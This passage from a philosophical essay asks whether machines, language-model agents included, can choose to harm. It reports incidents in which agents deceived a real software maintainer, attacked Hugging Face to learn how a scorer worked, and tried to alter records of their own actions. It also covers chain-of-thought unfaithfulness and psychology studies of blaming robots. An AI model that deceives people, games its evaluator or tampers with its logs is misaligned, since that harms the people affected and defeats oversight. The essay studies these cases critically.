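The deception was a means, because the code could get into the project only if a maintainer approved it, and he would approve it only if he was fooled. Once he saw through the deception, that plan failed. AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task", which is right in that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But the phrase could suggest that the deception was a side effect, like the civilian deaths that the tactical bomber foresees. If the code had gone in, the people who installed it would also have suffered. Their harm would have been a means if the agent needed to get into their computers, and otherwise a side effect.

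The agent was not forced to misbehave. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In others, it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

It is harder to say whether the agent had a real person in mind. Exercises like this one normally run on simulated networks, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent represented the maintainer as a character in the exercise, it intended to fool a character, though its target was a real person. Similarly, a man who shoots a person he mistook for a target dummy has not chosen to shoot a person, though we would want to know how carefully he looked. But the maintainer's replies came from a real account on a public website, and the agent changed its behaviour in response to them. AISI says its evidence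 so far is mixed.

### Can we believe what the agents wrote?

Much of the evidence in these cases is the models' chain of thought, the text they wrote before they acted. It seems to provide a transcript of what the model was thinking at the time, which courts never have for a human defendant.

What an agent writes about its plans is worth taking seriously because it may help cause the agent's actions, not only describe them. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If an agent writes that it needs to learn how the scorer works, that sentence can affect what it does next.

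But a model's chain of thought can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can also be false. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

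These results may matter less for long, complicated plans. A model can follow a hint or add two numbers without writing anything down, but it would be hard for an agent to plan a break-in over several days that way. The agents at OpenAI also showed great interest in altering the records of their actions but almost none in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to impress someone.

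The agents' actions also support METR's account of their motive. They already had the proof they needed, so most of them would have gained little by stealing answers. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and the test, although that coordinator's record ends soon afterwards.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it used AI agents to read them. These readers sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts in 89, so most agents stated both motives. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about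 5% of the attackers, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

An experiment would be better evidence than any amount of reading. Investigators could restart an agent just before it joined the attack and tell it exactly how the scorer worked. If it then left Hugging Face alone, this would support METR's account. The experiment would resemble formal tests of intention, in which researchers fix an outcome and check whether behaviour changes. METR could not try this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

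### Do language models understand harm?

Language models do well on the obvious tests of understanding harm in the minimal sense, which does not require feeling. They can say that a vaccination hurts but does good, that a silent person may be badly injured, and that a hot plate would hurt Ben as well as Ann. They can usually also say who might come to harm, and how, in an invented case that nobody has written about, such as a robot that sorts sleeping hedgehogs by weight.

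A sceptic can reply that a model has read millions of descriptions of people getting hurt and is only producing more text like them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why this possibility is hard to keep in mind. Descartes thought that only a being with reason could use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations, and until recently machines gave people little reason to disagree, so we are used to treating fluent language as a sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues call this illusion "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. People responded this way even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

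The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think language models differ from ELIZA because the impression that ELIZA is really talking to you soon disappears, but with a language model it lasts. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a longer-lasting impression may only be a better illusion. They want people to judge each mental capacity separately, by how the system works as well as by its output, and they don't claim that every attribution of such a capacity to a machine is mistaken.

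Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found the model's internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Changing the coordinates in the kitchen robot's memory was the same kind of test. The result shows that a model can combine representations to reach an answer and does not just repeat phrases it has read. But the experiment did not test a representation of harm, and a representation that guides an answer to a question may not guide what an agent does with its tools. To show that an agent used a representation of harm in choosing what to do, researchers would need to find one, alter it and see the agent's actions change.

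Another objection is that models only play roles. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when it was called Alex, whereas a person who cared about cancer patients would probably still care about them after a change of name. This is a good reason to doubt that the model had stable values, but not that it understood harm, because a model has to represent what hurts people to play either a villain or a nurse convincingly.

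A more serious objection is that models have nothing at stake. This objection also applies to robots trained with penalties. If Véliz is right that understanding harm takes feeling, models do not fully understand it. Even so, they are not in the same position as Reben's arm. Someone born unable to feel pain could still choose to hurt Ann if he knew that needles hurt other people and used one on her for that reason.

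Current language models therefore probably understand harm in the minimal sense, though the evidence from their internal workings is limited. That removes the simplest reason to deny that they can choose to harm someone. But it doesn't show that any particular agent has chosen to, because a system can have information about harm and still act without using it, as Parks did while asleep.

### Dung's five dimensions of agency

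People who agree about what a language-model agent understands may still disagree about whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung argues that this should not be a yes-or-no question. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can score higher on some than on others. Dung wrote before the incidents of 2026, so the placements in the table apply his account but are not his own.

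| Dimension | What it takes | Reben's arm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations | None | Clear, since agents kept trying new ways past the scorer |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity and, at a higher level, relying on learning | None | Mixed, since it needs a prompt but can then work for days |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | None | High on the internet, low elsewhere |
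| Planning | Having learned to take steps that pay off only later | None | High |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them | None | Disputed |

The arm can draw blood, but it scores nothing for efficacy because, according to Dung, the other four dimensions all depend on having a goal. His own example is a robot that selects its movements at random. He says it isn't an agent because it pursues nothing, even though it might seem autonomous and effective.

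Dung says that a plain language model also scores low on autonomy and efficacy, because it only produces text, and only when someone prompts it. Developers added much of what was missing by connecting models to tools and letting them run on their own.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension to judge. For Dung, a system has beliefs if its information about the world is separate enough from its goals to combine with other goals, has some structure, and changes in response to evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack arguably met these conditions. They also wrote what looks like reflection on their reasons, as when one weighed its reluctance to give up its own task against fairness to the others. We can tell whether this was reflection or a good imitation only as far as we can trust the written reasoning.

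None of the five dimensions concerns harm. A system that managed a power grid could score highly on all of them without any representation of a person. Dung's account helps to show whether a system can choose, but not whether it chose harm.

### A typology from August 2026

Fourie's typology classifies the type of agency a system would have, rather than how much it has. Its three dimensions are whether the agency is moral or legal, whether it belongs to an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human. These give eight types, which he rates as conventional, contested or controversial.

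| Type | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | An adult who can be blamed (conventional) | An AI system that can be blamed (controversial) |
| Individual, legal | An adult who signs a contract (conventional) | An animal or AI system with legal duties (controversial) |
| Collective, moral | A nation to blame for a war (contested) | A company to blame for a disaster (contested) |
| Collective, legal | A nation that owes reparations (contested) | A company that can be sued (conventional) |

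A single language-model agent would belong to one of the two controversial types, if it belongs to any. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the requirements for moral agency. He takes legal agency more seriously for cases where no human decision explains what a system did, and he would add it to the responsibility of developers and users. He also mentions stricter philosophers who would reject even legal agency. Xabier Barandiaran and a co-author argued in 2025 that current language models are not agents, by the same standards that exclude the kitchen robot.

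Reben's arm would fall into the same two categories, since it is also an individual and not human. This shows a limit of the typology, which classifies agents but provides no test for whether something is an agent. A parliament could give the arm legal duties, but the arm could do nothing to meet them.

Fourie opens with the AISI incident, but human decisions may explain what happened. By AISI's own account, people there had opened the internet connection, switched off the filters, and made mistakes in some of the instructions, and nobody watched the runs as they happened.

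The Hugging Face attack also raises the question of whether to count one agent or 700. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company is an agent in its own right because its organisation chart and decision rules turn what its members do into decisions of the company. The agents had a rough version of both, with coordinators who handed out assignments and conventions for vetoing risky plans. But the system had existed for only a few days, and METR reports that it sometimes broke down into conflict, so it was closer to a crowd starting to organise itself than to a company.

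### What we know about awareness in these systems

Language-model agents have awareness in the sense of access to at least some information, since they can read a message, refer to it an hour later and change their plans. It is less clear how much access models have to their own internal states. In another 2025 study at Anthropic, Lindsey artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is some evidence of access, though not of reliable access.

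Nobody knows whether these systems experience anything. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with several scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The theories disagree, and researchers still have no accepted test. Partly for this reason, Dung defines agency without mentioning experience, and he leaves open whether some kinds of agency require experience in practice.

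We can't settle this by asking the models, because they learned to write from people, who often describe their feelings. Before giving up its own chance of passing, one agent in OpenAI's test wrote that it was doing an "emotional check" and that its gut was against the idea. Since the agent has no gut and a person in its position might have written the same thing, its words don't show whether it felt anything.

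## How people judge robots that do wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether any machine can choose to do harm, but people often blame machines anyway. Psychologists have studied when this happens, and what traits people think a machine needs to choose, act intentionally or deserve blame.

### The robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie introduced itself, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the students on their shoes. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt, in which anyone who spotted seven items within two minutes would win $20. The researchers had made the game so easy that everyone succeeded, but Robovie always said the student had found only five.

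According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most of the students argued with the robot, Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than a person who had done the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

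The 65% figure includes students who thought Robovie was only slightly accountable. The script may also have raised the figure. Time quotes Robovie telling a player "I am responsible", and the researchers called this part of the script "Claiming Responsibility; Asserting Authority". Vending machines don't say they are responsible, so the comparison was also between a machine that claimed responsibility and one that didn't.

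Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that half the students thought Robovie was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions. About three-quarters said that it could think and that they could forgive it. Ackerman finds it curious that fewer held it accountable, since forgiving someone normally implies that they did something to forgive. One possible explanation is that forgiving can mean deciding that nobody is to blame. In an interview printed in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), one student compared forgiving Robovie to forgiving a dog that gets mud on the furniture, which people do by telling themselves that it is just a dog.

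A researcher hidden in another room was controlling Robovie, so the robot had not decided anything. The team had planned for every player to lose. The students who suspected cheating were right that the game was rigged, but they blamed the robot instead of the researchers.

### Moving triangles

People see intentions in things much simpler than a talking robot. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and many described the large triangle as a bully who chased the other two.

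Presumably none of these students believed that a triangle could be cruel. "The big triangle chases the little one" describes a complicated pattern of movement more quickly and memorably than a list of positions and speeds would. We should therefore not assume that someone who says a robot "went for" her hand is making a claim about the robot's mind. She may only be describing how the movement looked.

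Kahn and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of what people believe, because they lasted about 50 minutes and the interviewers asked the students for their reasons. Some students granted Robovie something and then took it back. For example, one said that it could act upset but would not really be upset.

### What people require for choice

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle (2014) wanted to know what people look for when they decide whether someone has free will. According to Brown University, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters:

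- an ordinary human
- a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

The volunteers read about seven things the character had done wrong and rated how much blame it deserved for each. They then answered questions about its abilities and whether it had a soul.

Volunteers blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most. They blamed the robot and the human without self-control least, although most thought this human had a soul. The best predictors of blame were whether volunteers thought the character could make intentional choices and whether they thought it was free from other people's control.

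In a second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, the researchers chose four characters to test the effect of having a soul separately from the effect of being able to choose. The ordinary human had both, the human without self-control had only a soul, the cyborg had only the ability to choose, and the robot had neither. Although 68% of the volunteers said they believed in souls, whether a character had a soul did not affect how much they blamed it.

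The volunteers treated the human without self-control much as the Canadian jury treated Kenneth Parks, whom it acquitted because he may have been asleep. They did not blame the human character just for being human, or excuse the cyborg for having a metal body. This suggests that people would blame a robot if they thought it could make choices. The volunteers were judging imaginary characters, so the experiment does not show whether any real robot can do so. An engineer would have to examine the robot to find out.

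### Does unpredictability matter to people?

Reben argued that his finger-pricking robot makes decisions because he cannot predict what it will do. An experiment suggests that many people would find this argument more persuasive than they should. Björnsson and Shepherd (*Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, 2020) asked people to imagine a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Some read that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, making the machine deterministic, while others read that the same inputs could produce different behaviour, making it indeterministic.

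Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that the machine probably had a conscious mental life. The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. Björnsson and Shepherd found a similar difference when they repeated the experiment with new participants and removed a reference to conscious decisions from the question. In a third experiment, with 300 people, determinism also affected ratings of the machine's free will and moral responsibility, and of whether it deliberated and made choices.

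They also compared a machine that scientists could predict and control with one they could not. This made no clear difference to ratings of consciousness, but it had a small effect on ratings of choice and free will.

Hardly anyone, though, would think Reben's arm was more likely to feel joy if radioactive decay determined when it pricked people. The participants may have pictured the deterministic machine as a clockwork toy and the other machine as something more like themselves, and were probably not treating randomness as a kind of mind.

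### Feeling and reasoning

Joshua Shepherd had earlier asked people about a robot called Sal who finds a wallet and, depending on the version, steals or returns it. According to *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, people tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that robots like him feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. They tended not to if they had read that the robots do none of these things, although the robots look, talk and act just like humans.

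Shepherd changed feeling and deliberation together, so his experiment does not show which of them mattered. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wanted to find out which features of consciousness people connect with free will. They point out that many philosophical theories of free will emphasise reasoning, which a machine could conceivably do without feeling anything. Their own explanation gives emotion a larger role, building on the philosopher Peter Strawson's idea that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. On this view, we resent someone who shows us ill will, and we may doubt that a being without emotions can show us either good or ill will.

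Data in Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* suggest that people do not tie choice to feeling so closely. They asked 886 people to imagine a duplicate of themselves, which was either an android whose computer perfectly simulated their brain or a molecule-for-molecule physical copy. The table shows how strongly people agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

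| The duplicate would... | Android | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| make choices | 4.93 | 5.02 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |

People were more doubtful that the android would feel pain, but about as willing to say that it would make choices and be responsible for them. Only the difference for pain was statistically significant. The evidence is limited because, on average, people still agreed slightly that the android would feel pain. The android was also a copy of the participant's own mind, so its choices would presumably be much like the participant's.

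People also seem willing to assign some responsibility to existing machines that they believe have little or no feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 things, including AI systems, animals and objects. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and thought AI systems in general felt very little. But they rated a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

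Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults and found that about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some experience. This result and the rating for ChatGPT can both be true, because someone who gives ChatGPT a very low rating for experience still counts among the two-thirds if the rating isn't zero. Many such ratings give an average close to that of a rock.

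### What children expect of a robot

Adults may repeat what they have heard in stories about robots. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, tested 32 children aged five to seven. Some watched videos of a toy humanoid robot called Robovie, and others watched a boy called Billy. Both always played a science game, Robovie because of its programming and Billy because his parents were scientists. The children predicted whether the character they had watched would play the science game next or switch to a history game, and said whether the character "chose to" or "had to" play it.

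When there was no reason to avoid the science game, nearly all the children predicted that Robovie and Billy would play it. When the science game was broken, most expected both to switch games. When playing it would hurt another player's feelings, most children expected Billy to switch, but they were divided about whether Robovie would.

The children apparently thought that a robot could change its usual behaviour to get around a practical problem, but were less sure that it would do so to spare someone's feelings. This distinction is sensible, since the kitchen robot could do the first but not the second.

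Flanagan and colleagues also conclude that the children credited the robot and the boy with a similar ability to choose, but the evidence for this is weak. When the children were asked whether each "chose to" or "had to" play the other game, their answers did not differ significantly from guessing, even for Billy, except when the science game was broken. In that case, most said that both had to. With only 32 children, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the robot and the boy.

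### A robot without the concept of human health

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart came closer to asking people about a machine that does not understand harm. They invented Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer despite a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater, which could make people nearby ill. Each of the 347 participants read one of three versions of the story.

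| Version of Jarvis | Abilities | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated | Has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health | Less knowledge of the risk and less blame than the other two |
| Semi-sophisticated | Also has the concepts of pollution and human health, uses language, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel | More knowledge and more blame |
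| Sophisticated | Also has something like emotions, such as "distress" learned from a low battery | No clear difference from the semi-sophisticated version |

The version of Jarvis accounted for about 35% of the variation in how far people agreed that it knew it was putting people's health at risk, and about 13% of the variation in how much they blamed it. Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to either rating, so the participants were not blaming Jarvis just because something bad had happened.

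This fits the view that a machine has to represent people as beings that can be hurt before it can choose to hurt them. However, the semi-sophisticated version gained several abilities at once. Kneer and Stuart think the important one was its ability to form hypotheses about people's minds, but it might have been the concept of human health, or even the use of language. To find out, they could describe a robot that has the concept of human health but cannot speak or guess what anyone is thinking. The emotions they added were also not very convincing, since a participant might reasonably doubt that a robot with a low battery feels distress.

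More puzzlingly, people judged it about equally wrong for all three versions to use the fertilizer, even though they blamed the unsophisticated one less. Kneer and Stuart infer that people saw even the unsophisticated robot as enough of an agent to do something wrong. But "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" might only mean that Jarvis should not have used it. A driver can likewise say that a navigation system was wrong to send them down a flooded road without accusing the system of anything.

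Kneer and Stuart also found that people judged the company less harshly when it used a more sophisticated robot. They worry that companies could use such robots to shift blame onto their machines. The effect was statistically significant for how reckless people thought the company was and how wrongly they thought it had acted, but fell just short of significance for blame. The harsher judgement of a company with a simpler robot may also be deserved, because it is more careless to put a robot with no concept of human health in charge of chemicals than to use a better one.

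### Do people mean it literally?

People who say that a robot "knew" about a danger may be speaking loosely. Stuart and Kneer tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They expected people to say that AI systems do not "really" know things, and to blame them less than humans or companies. In the later paper, Kneer and Stuart report that participants could say either that an AI system knew what it was doing or that it only "knew", in quotation marks. Most did not choose the option with quotation marks, and they attributed mental states to the system to the same degree as to humans and companies.

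People may therefore mean such statements literally and still be claiming little. If "the system knew" means that it had the information and could use it, the statement is true of many machines. Stuart and Kneer similarly say that artificial agents uncontroversially meet the standard set by some accounts of knowledge or awareness. A participant can agree that Jarvis knew the risk without agreeing that it felt anything or weighed the villagers' health against the potatoes.

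### The Knobe effect

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's judgements about intention depend partly on whether the result is good or bad. He asked people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

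Other people read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally. In both stories he foresaw the side effect without aiming for it, but people were much more willing to call it intentional when it was bad.

Philosophers and psychologists have explained this in different ways. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how we ordinarily understand intentional action, not just something that distorts it. Others think people want to blame the chairman and worry that calling the harm unintentional would sound like an excuse. Another suggestion is that people show they are willing to break a norm when they knowingly break it, but show nothing about their attitude to it when they happen to comply.

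Whichever explanation is right, "intentional" in a survey does not always mean what it means in the doctrine of double effect. Many of the people Knobe surveyed in the park would probably have said that the tactical bomber killed the civilians intentionally, although he did not aim at their deaths. If they said that a machine killed someone intentionally, they would not necessarily mean that it aimed at the death.

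The effect is also a reason to be careful when a machine causes harm. Suppose Kneer and Stuart told some participants that the fertilizer had a 20% chance of *purifying* the groundwater, and asked whether Jarvis intentionally improved people's health when that happened. People might say no, but say that Jarvis intentionally damaged people's health in the original story, even though Jarvis gave no weight to anybody's health in either case. An investigator who heard only the harmful version might then mistake a reaction to the harm for evidence about the robot.

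Knobe's chairman knew what the programme would do because the vice-president had told him. Reben's arm and the kitchen robot had no such information, so the Knobe effect is a poor reason to say that they hurt people intentionally. At most, the effect could lead people to call a harm intentional when a machine predicted it and acted anyway.

### From what people say to what is true

These experiments measure people's judgments of machines, which can be wrong, so they cannot show that a machine chose to harm someone. For example, in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Gary (2014) showed 80 adults a video of Robovie working with a person on a creative task. Half of them read that Robovie produced its own behaviour, and the other half read that somebody was controlling it remotely. The first group credited Robovie with significantly more agency. Both groups judged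 the same robot, so one of the two descriptions must have been false.

The way someone describes a machine can affect people's judgements even when the description is true. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, makes this the basis of an argument about consciousness:

1. Whether someone describes a system as a mechanism influences our intuitions about whether it could be conscious.
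2. Whether someone describes it as a mechanism is irrelevant to whether it is in fact conscious.
3. Therefore our intuitions about systems described as mechanisms are not a reliable guide to whether they are conscious.

She compares these intuitions with the moral judgements people make when there is a bad smell, which tend to be harsher even though the smell is irrelevant. Her targets include Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. Readers learn about the mechanism first, so they are unlikely to see the room as an agent that understands anything.

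Adleberg's argument also applies to choice. Someone who has learned that a pricking arm works by multiplying by 21 and adding 17 will be less inclined to say that it chooses than someone who has only put a finger under it. But the arithmetic alone is not a good reason to deny that the arm chooses, because people could describe a human brain as a mechanism too, and such a description can make them overlook a mind. The better reason is that a complete description of the arm would include nothing that represents Ann or favours hurting her.

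A serious reply to this is that words like "choose" get their meaning from how people use them, and we have no independent standard of choice to compare the robot with. If competent speakers who knew all the facts about a machine consistently said that it chose, it would be odd for a philosopher to insist that they were all mistaken. Nahmias and colleagues make the more moderate demand that a theory of free will should either fit what people ordinarily understand by it or explain why people go wrong.

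How well this reply works depends on the kind of word. A plant is a weed if gardeners don't want it there, so a botanist cannot discover that gardeners have always been wrong to call dandelions weeds. But people used to call whales fish, and they were wrong because of facts about whales. What people were trying to pick out with the word "fish" helped determine which facts mattered, but not what those facts were.

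"Choose" is more like "fish" in this respect. The experiments help show which facts matter to people when they use the word. Monroe and colleagues' volunteers cared about whether someone could form intentions and was free from other people's control, and Kneer and Stuart's participants cared about what the robot was able to know. These findings are useful evidence against a philosopher who defines choice in a way nobody else would recognise. But to find out whether a particular machine has these abilities, we have to study the machine rather than survey people.

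The reply is stronger for accountability, because blame is a practice among people, who partly set its rules. But agreeing to blame a machine would not be enough to make blaming it useful. For example, reproaching Reben's robot arm would not improve it, no matter how many people did so.

The way people use words can also change. In 1950, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People may likewise come to say that a coin-sorting machine chooses where each coin goes. They would be right, because "choose" would then mean roughly what "select" means now. But we would still need a way to distinguish the coin sorter from a man who pricks Ann because he knows it will hurt her.
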